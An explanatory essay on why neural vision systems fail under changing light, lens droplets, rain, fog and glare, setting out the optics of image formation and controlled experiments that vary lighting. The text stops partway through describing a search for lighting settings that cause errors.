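# Failures of neural vision under changing light, water droplets and weather, and the case for physics-aware perception

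## What a physical nuisance is, and the argument for adding physics to vision

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as which objects are in view, where they are and how they are moving. Since about 2012, most of it has used neural networks, programs that learn from example images instead of following rules written by a person. Cars, delivery robots, drones and roadside cameras use these networks outdoors, where the sun moves, rain leaves drops on the lens, fog reduces contrast, and wind shakes the trees and sometimes the camera. These conditions don't change which objects are there, but they can change the network's answer, sometimes badly. One group of researchers wants to fix this by building physics into vision systems. Others expect that more varied data or better sensors will be enough.

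### How a vision network learns, and how people score it

A computer represents a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic, governed by millions of adjustable values called weights, and produces an answer, such as a label or a box around a pedestrian. The answers are useless until the network is trained. For training, people label a large set of images with the right answers, and a formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from each label. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times across the images. No one programs in physical facts, such as the existence of the sun, so the weights come to encode whatever regularities in the pictures lower the loss.

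The builders then test the network on labelled images that they kept out of training. Yuille and Liu (2018) point out in their opinion paper *Deep Nets* that this procedure assumes that training and test images are random draws from one probability distribution, and that the sample is large enough to represent it. If so, a good test score predicts good results on further in-distribution images, meaning images from the same range and frequency of conditions, but it predicts nothing about other images. Kadambi, de Melo and colleagues (2023) note in *Incorporating physics into data-driven computer vision* that theoretical bounds on a network's error also hold only if the training data and the unseen data share a distribution, which nobody can verify in practice.

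Two scores are very common in this field. The first, mean intersection over union (mIoU), measures how well a network labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. For the car class, the intersection is the number of pixels that the network marked as car and that really are car. The union is the number that the network marked as car, that really are car, or both. The score is the intersection divided by the union. If a car covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900, of which 800 are right, the score is 800/1,100, or about 0.73. The mIoU is the mean of these scores over all the classes.

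mAP, or mean average precision, measures how well a network finds objects and draws boxes around them. The network assigns a confidence to each box, and a box counts as a hit if it overlaps a real object closely enough. The boxes are ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are hits, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes. Both scores run from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 as percentages, and higher is better. Neither accounts for the weather, because each pools all the images in the test set.

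### Scene and nuisance

The standard way to be precise about all this is to write the image as

$$x = g(s, n)$$

where $s$ is the scene (the objects, their shapes and positions), $n$ is the nuisance, and $g$ is the process that turns the two into a picture $x$. Soatto (2011), in *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information*, uses the same form with other letters. A nuisance variable is something that changes the image but not the correct answer. Soatto and Chiuso (2014), in *Visual Representations*, give as examples the illumination, the viewpoint, partial occlusion and unknown properties of the sensor, and they add that the list depends on the task. For a network that looks for pedestrians, fog is a nuisance. For one that decides whether to switch on the fog lamps, fog is the answer.

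A robust model is then one whose answer depends on $s$ alone. If $f$ is the model, $f(g(s, n))$ stays the same when $n$ changes and $s$ does not. (A model that answers "car" to every picture also passes this test, so the answer has to be right as well.)

Can ordinary training produce such a model, without anyone writing down what the nuisances are? To some extent it can, and there is a theorem behind this. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, consider the internal summary $z$ that a network computes from an image $x$ in order to give an answer $y$. Writing $I(a; b)$ for the amount of information that one quantity carries about another, they prove that if $z$ keeps everything in the image that bears on the answer, then

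$$I(z; n) \le I(z; x) - I(x; y).$$

The left side of the inequality is how much the summary retains about the nuisance, and the right side is how much it retains about the image beyond what the task needs. Removing that excess therefore also removes the information about the nuisance, even if nobody has identified it. This favours learning from data alone. But every term refers to one fixed distribution of images, so the result guarantees nothing about a kind of glare absent from that distribution.

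Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as statistically independent of the answer, but real datasets often break that condition. Yuille and Liu recall that in Caltech101, an early dataset, fish were the only objects with water behind them. A network could therefore score well on fish by detecting water, even though the background doesn't determine what an object is in the world at large.

### Nuisances that rearrange information and nuisances that destroy it

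Suppose a camera records brightness from 0 to 255. If the light falls by half, every value falls by half, and doubling them recovers the original apart from rounding. But if low sun shines into the lens, two patches of road that should read 300 and 900 are both recorded as 255. The overexposure has destroyed the difference between them, so no arithmetic on the recorded values can recover it.

Soatto draws this line between invertible and non-invertible nuisances. In his simplified model of a camera, changes of viewpoint and contrast are invertible, while occlusion, cast shadows, sensor noise and the rounding of brightness into steps are not. In the notation above, a nuisance destroys information when two different scenes give the same picture, $g(s_1, n) = g(s_2, n)$. If the two scenes call for different answers, any model must get one of them wrong. More generally, no computation on an image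 can add information about the scene. This is the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. A model may still guess well, but the extra information then comes from context or earlier frames.

Real nuisances tend to shift from reversible to irreversible as they get stronger. Light fog lowers contrast in a way that software could in principle reverse, but thick fog pushes the remaining contrast below the sensor's noise. Asking whether fog breaks the network is therefore too coarse, and we also need to ask how much of the information the network needs is still in the image.

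### Distribution shift, brittleness and the trouble with averages

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. When nuisances shift, the link between scene and correct answer stays the same and only the distribution of $n$ changes, as when a car trained in California is driven in Norway in November. Brittleness is a large loss of performance from a change that leaves the task just as solvable. A network that misses a pedestrian completely hidden by fog is therefore not brittle, since no one could have found that pedestrian in the picture.

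Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, used the word more loosely in a 2020 report, applying it to any algorithm that can't cope once conditions depart from "a narrow set of assumptions". The news story that quotes her, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, describes a program that first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time. The case shows that a shift in conditions can severely reduce accuracy, but because the sensor, the angle and the number of targets all changed at once, it doesn't show which change was responsible.

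Yuille and Liu give a cleaner example, from an experiment in which researchers moved a virtual camera around a computer-generated sofa. Faster-RCNN, a widely used object detector at the time, had an average precision of 1.0 with the camera 30 degrees above the horizontal, but only 0.1 at 60 degrees from the same side. The sofa was the same and remained in view. Yuille and Liu suggest that this is perhaps because the training photographs favoured some viewpoints. The example covers only one sofa and a detector about ten years old, but it shows the pattern to look for, which is a sharp drop in score when a single factor changes and the right answer stays the same.

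A single overall score can hide a collapse like that almost completely. Imagine a detector that is right in 97% of clear frames and 40% of frames with glare, and suppose that glare affects 2% of frames. Its average accuracy is

$$0.98 \times 0.97 + 0.02 \times 0.40 = 0.9586,$$

or 95.9%, barely a point below its accuracy in clear conditions. Yet the error rate is 60% in glare and 3% otherwise, a factor of 20. Glare accounts for about 29% of all the errors while occupying 2% of the frames. And a developer who watches only the average gains as much from lifting clear-weather accuracy from 97% to 98.2% as from abolishing every error in glare.

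The problem is worse if errors cluster, as they do with glare. A car driving west at sunset may have glare in every frame for minutes, so the average error rate over a year is a poor guide to the risk on that road at that hour. In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* (The Gradient, 2019), a shorter version of their paper, Yuille and Liu recommend focusing on the worst cases instead of the average wherever a failure could have severe consequences, such as in self-driving cars.

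### Two things that "physics" can mean

People who want vision to include physics mean either optics or the everyday behaviour of objects, and they don't always say which. Optics describes how light leaves the sun, bounces off surfaces, scatters in the air and passes through the lens. In everyday behaviour, objects fall, persist when hidden, and don't pass through each other. Psychologists call people's grasp of this behaviour "intuitive physics".

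In the notation above, optics is knowledge about $g$, the process that makes the picture. Intuitive physics is knowledge about $s$, including which scenes are possible and how they can change. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) is mostly about the everyday behaviour of objects. One of its illustrations shows a dog standing on a glass table that existing vision methods would struggle to detect. A person infers the table because otherwise the dog would be floating in mid-air. Kadambi and colleagues cover both optics and intuitive physics. They discuss equations for how haze scatters light, as well as flagging a tracker's output as an error when a pedestrian vanishes or reappears further away than anyone could have run.

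Popular accounts can blur the difference between the physics of how images form and the physics of how objects behave. An article in Communications of the ACM begins with changes in lighting and visibility and then turns to the flight of a baseball through air, as though the same remedy would work for both, which it might not. Knowing that pedestrians continue to exist when hidden could help a system when a water drop blocks one for a second, but it wouldn't explain how the drop bends light, and a perfect model of drops wouldn't show where the pedestrian went. The two kinds of physics also differ in how easily they can be built into a network. An equation for haze can go straight into a loss, whereas *Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes intuitive physics as meaningful but hard to incorporate directly in learning.

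### The case for physics-aware perception

Physics-aware perception is vision whose training data, structure or objective includes an explicit physical model. The argument for it comes down to four premises:

1. Networks fail systematically when nuisances change.
2. Ordinary data cannot cover the combinations of nuisances.
3. Physics describes the changes compactly.
4. A model given that description will fail less.

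"Systematically" means that the errors cluster in particular conditions instead of occurring at random. The sofa is an example, but much of the evidence Yuille and Liu had in 2018 came from networks that are now old, and experiments are needed to show whether newer ones fail in the same way.

Kadambi told Communications of the ACM that "we cannot build an exhaustive training set". Yuille and Liu calculate that thirteen settings for rendering one object, with a thousand values each, already give $10^{39}$ images. But a network doesn't need to see every combination if it can fill the gaps between those it has seen. Yuille and Liu suspect that networks interpolate well and extrapolate poorly, so this argument depends on whether next winter's fog lies between the training examples or beyond them, which the number of possible images doesn't settle.

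The claim that a few parameters can describe a nuisance is the easiest to accept, at least for some nuisances. Two angles fix the direction of the sun, and changing them can alter every pixel in an image. Yuille and Liu compare Newton's laws, which have few free parameters, to Ptolemy's model of the solar system, which predicted accurately but needed a lot of data to set its many epicycles.

A model given a physical description of the nuisance will not necessarily fail less. The equations may be too idealised for a real street, the system may be unable to measure the quantities they require, or the nuisance may already have destroyed the information. A large network may also have learned a good enough approximation by itself, in which case the equations add nothing. Kadambi and colleagues concede that purely physical methods often score lower than deep learning, and they recommend combining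 the two for problems where the physics is meaningful but inexact, such as object recognition in degraded visual conditions. They survey these approaches and argue for them, but do not test one against a rival. *Physics-Informed Computer Vision* (2023), which reviews more than 250 papers, still describes the field as being in its early days.

These researchers also want different things. Yuille and Liu call for models that build scenes out of parts and represent how a three-dimensional world causes images. Zhu and colleagues want systems with common sense, with physics as one of five ingredients alongside functionality, intent, causality and utility. Kadambi and colleagues come closest to the engineering proposal, and some of them have a stake in it. UCLA Samueli's *Hybrid AI-Powered Computer Vision Combines Physics and Big Data* (2023) reports that Kadambi co-founded a robotics company and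 that the Army Research Laboratory partly funded the work.

### The rival views

The simplest alternative is to train on more varied data. If a network fails in glare, engineers can film more scenes with glare. This requires no equations, and the new images include effects that the equations leave out. The past decade favours this approach. By Kadambi and colleagues' own account, computer vision turned away from physics mainly because learning from data performed better. They themselves recommend data-driven methods where the dataset is large and the setting departs from ideal physics, and a city street seems to fit that description.

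Rare cases are a problem for both collected data and physics. Tech Brew (2026) reports an example from Ed Olson, head of the self-driving company May Mobility: a person walking down the street with a disco ball. Each such case is rare, but their variety is in theory endless, which counts against relying on collected data. Physics helps with only part of the problem. Optics can explain the spots of light that the ball throws on the road, but not how to drive past the person carrying it.

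In practice, using more varied data and using physics overlap, because one way to get more varied data is to simulate it. An engineer can use the equations of fog to add fog to clear photographs, then train an ordinary network on the results. This is physics-aware perception by the definition above, because the physics is in the training set. The competing view is that enough recorded or loosely altered images will do, without any physical model.

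Better sensors are another option, and they have the stronger theoretical case when a nuisance destroys information. Soatto argues that processing passively gathered images cannot, in general, recover what a non-invertible nuisance removed, but that further sensing sometimes can, for example by moving around an obstacle, going closer, or taking more frames to average out the noise. A car can also carry radar, which uses radio waves, or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and each has different weaknesses from a camera. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites work by Bijelic and colleagues in which a system with several kinds of sensor maintained its performance in previously unseen bad weather. But if only the sun has moved, the camera may still be recording everything the task requires, and a second sensor would then be making up for a fault in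 the network.

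## Optical theory: what light, droplets and fog do to an image

Optics supplies the function $g$ in $x = g(s, n)$. The equations for sunlight on a matt wall, a water drop on a lens or a bank of fog are old, and most fit on one line. Together they form an image formation model, which predicts the picture a camera records from the surfaces, the light, the air and the lens. They also let us calculate how much an image changes when the sun moves, and whether software could reverse the change.

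### Lambert's law, and a roof whose edge disappears

A matt surface such as plaster or brick looks about equally bright from every side. What matters is the angle at which light reaches it. Johann Heinrich Lambert published the rule in 1760, and in modern notation it reads

$$I = \rho \, \max(0, \mathbf{n} \cdot \mathbf{l}).$$

Here $I$ is the brightness and $\rho$ is the albedo, the share of incoming light that the surface reflects. The bold $\mathbf{n}$ (unrelated to the nuisance $n$) is the surface normal, an arrow of length 1 pointing straight out of the surface. The arrow $\mathbf{l}$ points towards the light, and its length is the light's strength. For a light of strength 1, the product $\mathbf{n} \cdot \mathbf{l}$ is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when the light hits the surface head-on, 0 when the light grazes it, and negative when the light comes from behind.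 The maximum replaces negative values with 0, so a surface lit from behind is dark.

For example, an overhead camera views a roof with two 45-degree slopes covered in identical tiles. We assume an albedo of 1 to keep the numbers simple.

| Where the light comes from | Left slope | Right slope |
|---|---|---|
| Square on to the left slope | 1 | 0 |
| Straight above | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Square on to the right slope | 0 | 1 |

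In the morning, the roof's ridge appears as a sharp edge between a bright left side and a dark right side. At noon the edge vanishes, and by evening it has returned with the bright and dark sides swapped. Many filters in the first layer of a vision network do roughly the same thing as subtracting the right side's brightness from the left's. Although the roof hasn't changed, this subtraction gives +1 in the morning, 0 at noon and −1 in the evening.

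Edges that come from paint are fairly stable when the light changes, unlike edges that come from shape. On a flat roof with one half of albedo 0.8 and the other of 0.4, both halves share a normal, so the first is twice as bright as the second under any distant light that reaches them. Real objects have both kinds of edge. *What Is the Set of Images of an Object under All Possible Illumination Conditions?* (Belhumeur and Kriegman, 1998) shows two photographs of one face with the same expression and viewpoint. The light moved by less than 45 degrees between them, but only a small fraction of the edges appear in both.

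Lambert's law is an approximation. Car paint, windows and wet asphalt are partly mirrors, and a perfect mirror can produce any image, depending on its surroundings. The results below hold best for matt objects, so they will be less accurate for a street after rain.

### Light adds up

If two lamps shine on a scene, the image is the sum of the images that each lamp would give alone. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLight*, write this as

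$$\mathcal{T}(L_1 + L_2) = \mathcal{T}(L_1) + \mathcal{T}(L_2),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ stands for everything the scene does to light on its way to the camera. They put the rule to practical use. A robot arm in a curtained box repeated the same recorded movements under different settings of eight lamps, which gave 2,800 recordings. By mixing pairs of recordings in steps of one per cent, they computed 196,000 more under lighting that nobody had set up. The mixing has to use the sensor's raw values, because formats such as JPEG compress the brightness scale, and sums no longer come out right on a compressed scale.

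Adding light also produces ambiguity. If one lamp shines squarely on each slope of the roof, the brightnesses are (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). A single lamp directly overhead, 1.41 times as strong, also gives (1, 1), so no analysis of the image could distinguish the two arrangements.

Belhumeur and Kriegman studied the set of all images an object can produce under any combination of distant lights. An image with $k$ pixels can be treated as a point in $k$-dimensional space. Because light adds, the sum of any two images in the set also belongs to the set, and so does any image in it made brighter or dimmer. A set with these properties is a convex cone, and they call this one the illumination cone. For a convex matt object, they prove that the cone's dimension equals the number of distinct surface normals. The flat roof has one normal, so its cone is a single ray containing the 2:1 pattern at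 every level of brightness. The pitched roof has two normals, and its cone includes every possible pair of brightnesses, so the pitched roof can look exactly like the painted flat roof.

Finding an object's cone doesn't require photographing it under every light. Three numbers describe a single distant lamp (two for direction, one for strength), so any image without shadows is a weighted sum of three others taken under different lamps. Replacing every negative value in the sum with 0 gives the images with shadows. Belhumeur and Kriegman used this method on six almost shadowless pictures of one face and produced convincing new ones, including one with a sharp shadow across the ridge of the nose. Even in theory, an object whose normals point in all visible directions may need five pictures rather than three, and Belhumeur and Kriegman doubt that three would be enough for objects that aren't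 matt.

A ball has a different surface normal at almost every pixel, so its illumination cone has about as many dimensions as the picture has pixels, but most of those dimensions hardly matter. Belhumeur and Kriegman computed the cones of a box corner and a tennis ball, measured how much each independent direction contributed, and found that the contributions fell at least a hundredfold within the first fifteen directions. They conjectured that such cones are generally nearly flat, but could not prove it.

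Ronen Basri and David Jacobs later explained why, in a result that *Nine Points of Light* summarises. A matt patch gathers light from a whole hemisphere and weights it by the cosine of the angle, so fine detail in the surrounding light averages out. Spherical harmonics describe patterns on a sphere, much as sine waves describe a sound. There is one harmonic of degree 0 (uniform light), three of degree 1 (brighter on one side than on the other) and five of degree 2. Harmonics of higher degree have almost no effect on the shading of a convex matt object, so nine images, added in the right proportions, closely approximate the object under any distant lighting. According to *Nine Points of Light*, the number of dimensions needed rises a little when objects cast shadows on themselves, but stays fairly low.

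The case for physics-aware perception rests on the idea that physics can describe nuisances compactly, and nine numbers for all possible skies is a very compact description. But the nine images apply to only one object in one pose, and a car's camera records thousands of objects whose nine images nobody has computed.

### Why no useful measurement ignores the light completely

*In Search of Illumination Invariants*, by Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, proves that no measurement on images can always stay the same when the light changes and still differ between objects. This holds even for matt objects lit only by a single distant lamp. A network therefore cannot rely on such a measurement for objects that were not in its training data.

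The proof starts from any two pictures, say of a face and a teapot, and shows that one object could have produced both, looking like the face under one lamp and the teapot under another. A measurement unaffected by lighting must therefore give both pictures the same value. Because this holds for any two pictures, the measurement must give every picture the same value, which makes it useless for telling objects apart.

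The object is surprisingly easy to build on paper. Let one lamp shine from the left, at right angles to the camera's line of sight, and the other from behind the camera. Write $f(x, y)$ for how far the surface rises towards the camera at each pixel, and $N = \sqrt{1 + f_x^2 + f_y^2}$, where $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the slopes across and up the picture. Lambert's law gives the two images as

$$I_1 = \rho \, f_x / N, \qquad I_2 = \rho / N.$$

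Divide the first by the second, and both the albedo and $N$ cancel, leaving $f_x = I_1 / I_2$. So the slope at each pixel is the brightness of the face divided by the brightness of the teapot. Adding up the slopes from left to right gives the shape:

$$f(x, y) = f(0, y) + \int_0^x \frac{I_1(w, y)}{I_2(w, y)} \, dw.$$

The second image then determines the albedo, $\rho = I_2 N$. If any albedo would exceed 1, one can strengthen both lamps. The surface always rises to the right, so no part of it shades another. Chen and colleagues extend the construction to any pair of distant lamps except those whose sideways components cancel exactly.

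The theorem assumes that the pictures vary smoothly and contain no completely black pixels, and that any shape with any pattern of paint counts as a possible object. The basic version also leaves out light that bounces from one part of the object to another. When this light is included, Chen and colleagues prove the result only for measurements that vary continuously with the image. Allowing more kinds of lighting doesn't help, since a film projector can put any picture on a blank wall.

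For a street, the condition on possible objects matters most. The proof allows the face-and-teapot object, but nobody will ever encounter one. A system that knows which shapes and paints are common can assume it is absent and nearly always be right. The proof rules out certainty from a single image of an unrestricted object, but not good statistical guesses, which are what neural networks learn. Exact invariants also remain possible in narrower cases, such as flat objects or several images of the same thing under different lights.

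Chen and colleagues went on to find that the direction of the image gradient is usually stable under changing light. The gradient at each pixel is an arrow pointing towards the steepest increase in brightness. Its length changes a great deal with the light, but its direction changes much less. On a flat painted surface, the pattern of the paint always determines the direction. On a plain cylinder, the arrow is always at right angles to the axis, though it can reverse, as it did at the ridge of the roof.

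To measure this, they photographed 20 objects under 64 flashes mounted on a dome and collected more than 20 million gradients. They then used the gradient statistics to recognise ten people in 450 photographs, with one frontally lit picture of each person as a reference. When the light came from 50 to 77 degrees off to the side, comparing gradient directions gave 1.4% errors, against 65% for correlation, which compares brightness pixel by pixel. Illumination cones that included cast shadows made no errors, but needed several training pictures per person. Both methods succeeded by modelling what light does to a surface, but they were tested on only ten faces in a laboratory, where conditions are very different from those on a road.

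### A drop on the lens

Light bends when it passes between air and water. An adherent droplet, one on the camera lens or the glass in front of it, acts as a lens because rays meet its bulging surface at different angles and bend by different amounts. *Waterdrop Stereo* (You, Tan and colleagues, 2016) compares it to a fisheye lens, which squeezes a very wide view into a small circle.

By the standard formula, a thin water lens with one curved side has a focal length of $r/(1.33 - 1)$, or about three times its radius of curvature $r$, where 1.33 is the refractive index of water. A drop 4 mm wide with a curvature radius of 3 mm therefore focuses distant light about 9 mm behind it, forming a tiny, upside-down image of a wide area. You et al. estimate distances from several such images, since each drop on a pane shows the scene from a slightly different position. Their method needs the drops to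 be reasonably sharp in the photograph, but a driving camera focuses on things many metres away and records each drop as a smear.

*Learning From Synthetic Photorealistic Raindrop for Single Image Raindrop Removal* (Hao, You and colleagues, 2019) reproduces these effects by following each ray from the camera through the drop to the scene. Near the rim, some rays meet the surface so obliquely that they reflect back into the water. This gives real drops a dark edge, and the simulation colours the pixels for those rays black. It then blurs every drop with a disc 7 to 20 pixels wide.

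One ordinary water drop can hide a car. Suppose the drop is 4 mm wide and sits 50 mm in front of a 2 mm aperture, the opening that admits light. Light from any one distant point arrives as a parallel beam 2 mm wide. The drop intercepts the whole beam only if the beam falls entirely within the drop's width, which leaves the beam 4 − 2 = 2 mm of room to move. Seen from 50 mm away, those 2 mm span an angle of 2/50 = 0.04 radians, or about 2.3 degrees, the same angle as a car 1.8 m wide at 45 m. The drop also intercepts part of the beam in a fringe 0.04 radians wide on each side of this fully blocked region.

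If the drop is on a windscreen 300 mm in front of the camera, the core shrinks to 0.0067 radians, which is 30 cm at the distance of that car. A drop 1 mm wide is narrower than the beam, so it has no core, and it intercepts at most a quarter of the light from any point.

The recorded image follows a blending equation:

$$O = (1 - \alpha) B + R.$$

$O$ is what the camera records, $B$ is the clean background and $R$ is the light that arrives through the drop. The fraction of the beam that the drop intercepts, $\alpha$, is 1 in the core, between 0 and 1 in the fringe, and 0 elsewhere. Hao and colleagues simplify it to a mask of ones and zeros. Given $\alpha$ and $R$, the background in the fringe is $B = (O - R)/(1 - \alpha)$. The division amplifies the sensor's noise, doubling it at $\alpha = 0.5$ and multiplying it by ten at $\alpha = 0.9$. In the core, $B$ drops out of the equation.

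*Adherent Raindrop Detection and Removal in Video* (You, Tan and colleagues, 2013) repairs partly and fully blocked areas differently. It recovers the partly blocked areas by solving a blending equation, using the way brightness changes over time. For the fully blocked areas, it uses video completion, which fills a gap with material from elsewhere in the video. That works well for a building that was visible a moment ago, but it can't reveal a child who has just stepped into the blocked area.

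### Falling rain

A falling drop bends light in much the same way but disappears almost at once. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, use optics to add rain to clear photographs. They estimate that a falling drop has a field of view of about 165 degrees, compared with 70 to 100 for a common camera. In their model, 94% of the drop's brightness comes from light refracted from that field of view and 6% from light reflected from all around. Much of this light usually comes from the sky, so drops tend to be brighter than a dark background and hard to see against a pale one.

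A drop 2 mm wide falling at 6 m/s crosses its own width in a third of a millisecond. If the camera's exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, the drop covers any given pixel for about 3% of it and leaves a faint streak 6 cm long. With $\tau$ for the time the drop spends in front of the pixel, $T$ for the exposure and $D$ for the drop's brightness,

$$O = \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{T}\right) B + \frac{\tau}{T} D.$$

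The same blending equation applies to a falling drop, but the weight is the fraction of the exposure time during which the drop covers the pixel, rather than a fraction of the aperture. A drop of brightness 200 in front of a background of 50 raises the pixel only to 55. With the exposure shortened to 1 millisecond, the same drop raises it to 100. A wet lens is usually a more serious problem than falling drops because an adherent droplet stays in place for the whole exposure in every frame, so its fraction of the time is always 1.

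Garg and Nayar's *When Does a Camera See Rain?* shows that a suitable camera exposure time and depth of field (the range of distances in focus) can reduce or even eliminate visible rain before any software runs, without altering the scene's appearance. On a moving car, however, a long exposure smears nearby objects, because at 20 m/s the car travels 20 cm in 10 milliseconds.

Most drops are too far away to leave a streak. For the camera of KITTI, a widely used set of driving images, Halder and colleagues calculate that only 1.24% of the drops in rain of 50 mm an hour cover a pixel or more. The rest act together like thin fog. In the formula Halder and colleagues use, a fraction $e^{-0.312 R^{0.67} d}$ of the light survives, where $R$ now stands for the rainfall in millimetres an hour and $d$ for the distance in kilometres. At 50 mm an hour, 65% of the light survives over 100 m.

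### Fog

Fog does two things at once. Its droplets scatter light from the scene out of its path, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into the camera. This second contribution is the airlight, the grey-white glow that fills a foggy view. The German meteorologist Harald Koschmieder worked out the combined effect in the 1920s:

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A (1 - e^{-\beta d}).$$

$J$ is the brightness an object would have in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the airlight, $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ measures the thickness of the fog. Every object fades towards $A$ as distance increases.

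If two neighbouring patches are at the same distance, subtracting one brightness from the other cancels the airlight terms and leaves the original difference times $e^{-\beta d}$, so contrast falls exponentially with distance. By a common convention, visibility $V$ is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which Halder and colleagues give as the least that people can make out. This gives $V = -\ln(0.05)/\beta$, or about $3/\beta$.

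Fog with a visibility of 200 m has a $\beta$ of 0.015 per metre, which leaves 47% of the contrast at 50 m and 22% at 100 m. Such moderately thick fog reduces contrast far more than heavy rain, which leaves 65%. In the dense fog that Halder and colleagues cite, with a visibility of 37.5 m, less than 2% remains at 50 m.

Multiplying by $e^{\beta d}$ restores the contrast, but it also multiplies the noise, by 4.5 at 100 m in the 200 m fog. If two patches differ by 100 brightness levels in clear air and the sensor's noise is about 2 levels, the patches still differ by 22 levels at 100 m, well above the noise. At about 260 m, the difference is only as large as the noise. If the camera and the scene stay still, averaging 16 frames cuts the noise to a quarter, but this extends the limit only to about 350 m because contrast falls exponentially with distance.

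Fog also carries information about distance, because its effect on light grows with the distance the light has travelled. *Vision in Bad Weather* (Nayar and Narasimhan, 1999) uses this effect to recover three-dimensional structure from pictures taken in poor weather. For example, a nearly black car ($J$ close to 0) that appears half as bright as the airlight must be at the distance where $e^{-\beta d} = 0.5$, which is 46 m in the 200 m fog. This calculation assumes even fog in daylight, but real fog drifts in patches, and at night the headlights of the car carrying the camera supply much of the airlight.

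### Glare and the sensor's ceiling

When the sun shines towards a camera, some of its light scatters inside the lens and off dust or scratches on the glass. This scattered light forms a veil over the image, adding a roughly constant amount to the pixel values across a whole region. If a pedestrian has a pixel value of 20 and the road behind has a value of 60, on a scale with a maximum of 255, a veil of 100 raises them to 120 and 160. The pedestrian looks much paler, but the difference is still 40, and subtracting the veil restores the original values, apart from some extra noise from the added light.

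A veil of 240 would raise them to 260 and 300, but the sensor would record both as 255, and the pedestrian would disappear from the image. This is saturation, which also merged the two patches of sunlit road earlier. It begins abruptly, since the difference is still intact when both values are a few levels below 255.

Cameras shorten the exposure to avoid saturation. At a tenth of the exposure, the two values under the heavy veil become 26 and 30. Neither saturates, but the difference between them shrinks from 40 levels to 4, and rounding and noise obscure part of what remains. High-dynamic-range sensors, which record a much wider range of brightness in finer steps, reduce the problem. Software has to use that range before conversion to an ordinary image, which, as Jin and colleagues note, permanently discards information.

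### Which changes software could undo

Wind moves objects and cameras without altering any of these equations, so it is a separate matter. The other nuisances sort as follows.

| Nuisance | What software could undo in principle | What a single frame has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Change of light | Brightness of any surface that still receives light | Paint and shape in complete darkness |
| Drop on the lens | The fringe, where part of the aperture is clear | The core |
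| Falling streaks | Nearly all of it, since drops cover each pixel briefly | Small areas behind close drops in very short exposures |
| Fog | Contrast that stays above the sensor's noise | Contrast below the noise |
| Glare | Added light below the sensor's ceiling | Differences between saturated pixels |

The middle column makes fog and drops look easier to undo than they are. To undo fog, software needs the distance and the airlight, and to undo a drop it needs $\alpha$ and $R$, but one photograph supplies only one brightness per pixel and colour. If the airlight is 200 and a dark car with a clear-air brightness of 20 is far enough away for half its light to survive, the car has a brightness of 110 in the photograph. A paler car close by can have the same brightness. The sensor has lost nothing here, but the photograph alone can't distinguish the two cars, much as with the roof and the lamps.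 Telling them apart requires more information, such as data from a second sensor, an earlier frame, or knowledge of how cars and fog usually look.

A network only has to find the car, though, not restore the picture, and 22% of the contrast may be enough for that. Restoring the contrast adds no information, so it can help only a network that fails because the foggy picture looks unfamiliar. Training the network on foggy pictures might have the same effect, but neither remedy can recover anything in the right-hand column.

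## Controlled experiments that change the lighting and keep the objects fixed

Optics can predict how an image changes when the light moves, but not how a trained network will respond to the new image, so researchers keep the objects fixed, change the light and run the network again. An early example is *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), which used 30 three-dimensional computer models of street objects, such as school buses and traffic lights. Software generated pictures of each model in random positions and orientations under bright, medium and dark light. Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, labelled 83% of the pictures correctly from ordinary viewpoints. Over random poses, it labelled the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time.

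For each object, Alcorn and colleagues measured the largest gap in accuracy between any two light levels, and the median gap was 2.29 percentage points. That is small in absolute terms, but accuracy was only 3.09%, so it had almost no room to fall, and the gap was not small by comparison. The lamp also pointed straight down every time, so only its strength varied. The experiment established that strange poses made a network of that generation fail at any light level, but it didn't test how light affects a network that otherwise performs well.

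In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022), Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues tested networks on 92 objects in a simulated kitchen with 27 lighting environments. They changed one aspect of the scene at a time and measured the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct. If a network recognises 80 of 100 cups from a standard view, and still recognises 60 of those 80 after the change, its score is 75%. The other 20 cups, which it may have missed because renders differ from photographs, do not affect the score.

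Two tests by Ruiz and colleagues together hint at the effect of light. In one, the object turned on the spot while the camera and the light stayed put. In the other, the camera circled the object, which changed the light on the visible side as well as the view. A window behind the object, for example, could end up behind the camera. They compared ConvNext, which slides small filters across the image, with Swin, a transformer, which relates patches of the image to each other. ConvNext kept more of its correct answers in both tests, but its lead was larger when the camera circled. Ruiz and colleagues infer that ConvNext also copes better with changes of light, but the inference is loose because a circling camera changes the background too. Another of their findings has better support. On average, larger networks and networks trained on more varied photographs kept more correct answers under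 all the changes they tried, as people who favour more data over more physics would expect.

### Errors inside the training range

Both of these experiments used networks trained on photographs, so a network might have failed only because the test picture was unlike anything in training. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) ruled out that explanation in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They rendered about half a million images of objects from 11 categories. They drew the camera and light settings for the training and test images uniformly from the same ranges, so every test image was in-distribution by construction. Ten numbers describe the camera, and eleven describe each lamp, including its position, size and colour. Every scene had one to four lamps. All the objects had the same plain material and the same background, so a network could not use either as a clue.

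They then searched for errors close to images that a network had labelled correctly. The search over lighting works like this:

1. Start from a correctly labelled image and the settings that produced it.
2. Make several random variations of the light settings, all within the training range, and render each one.
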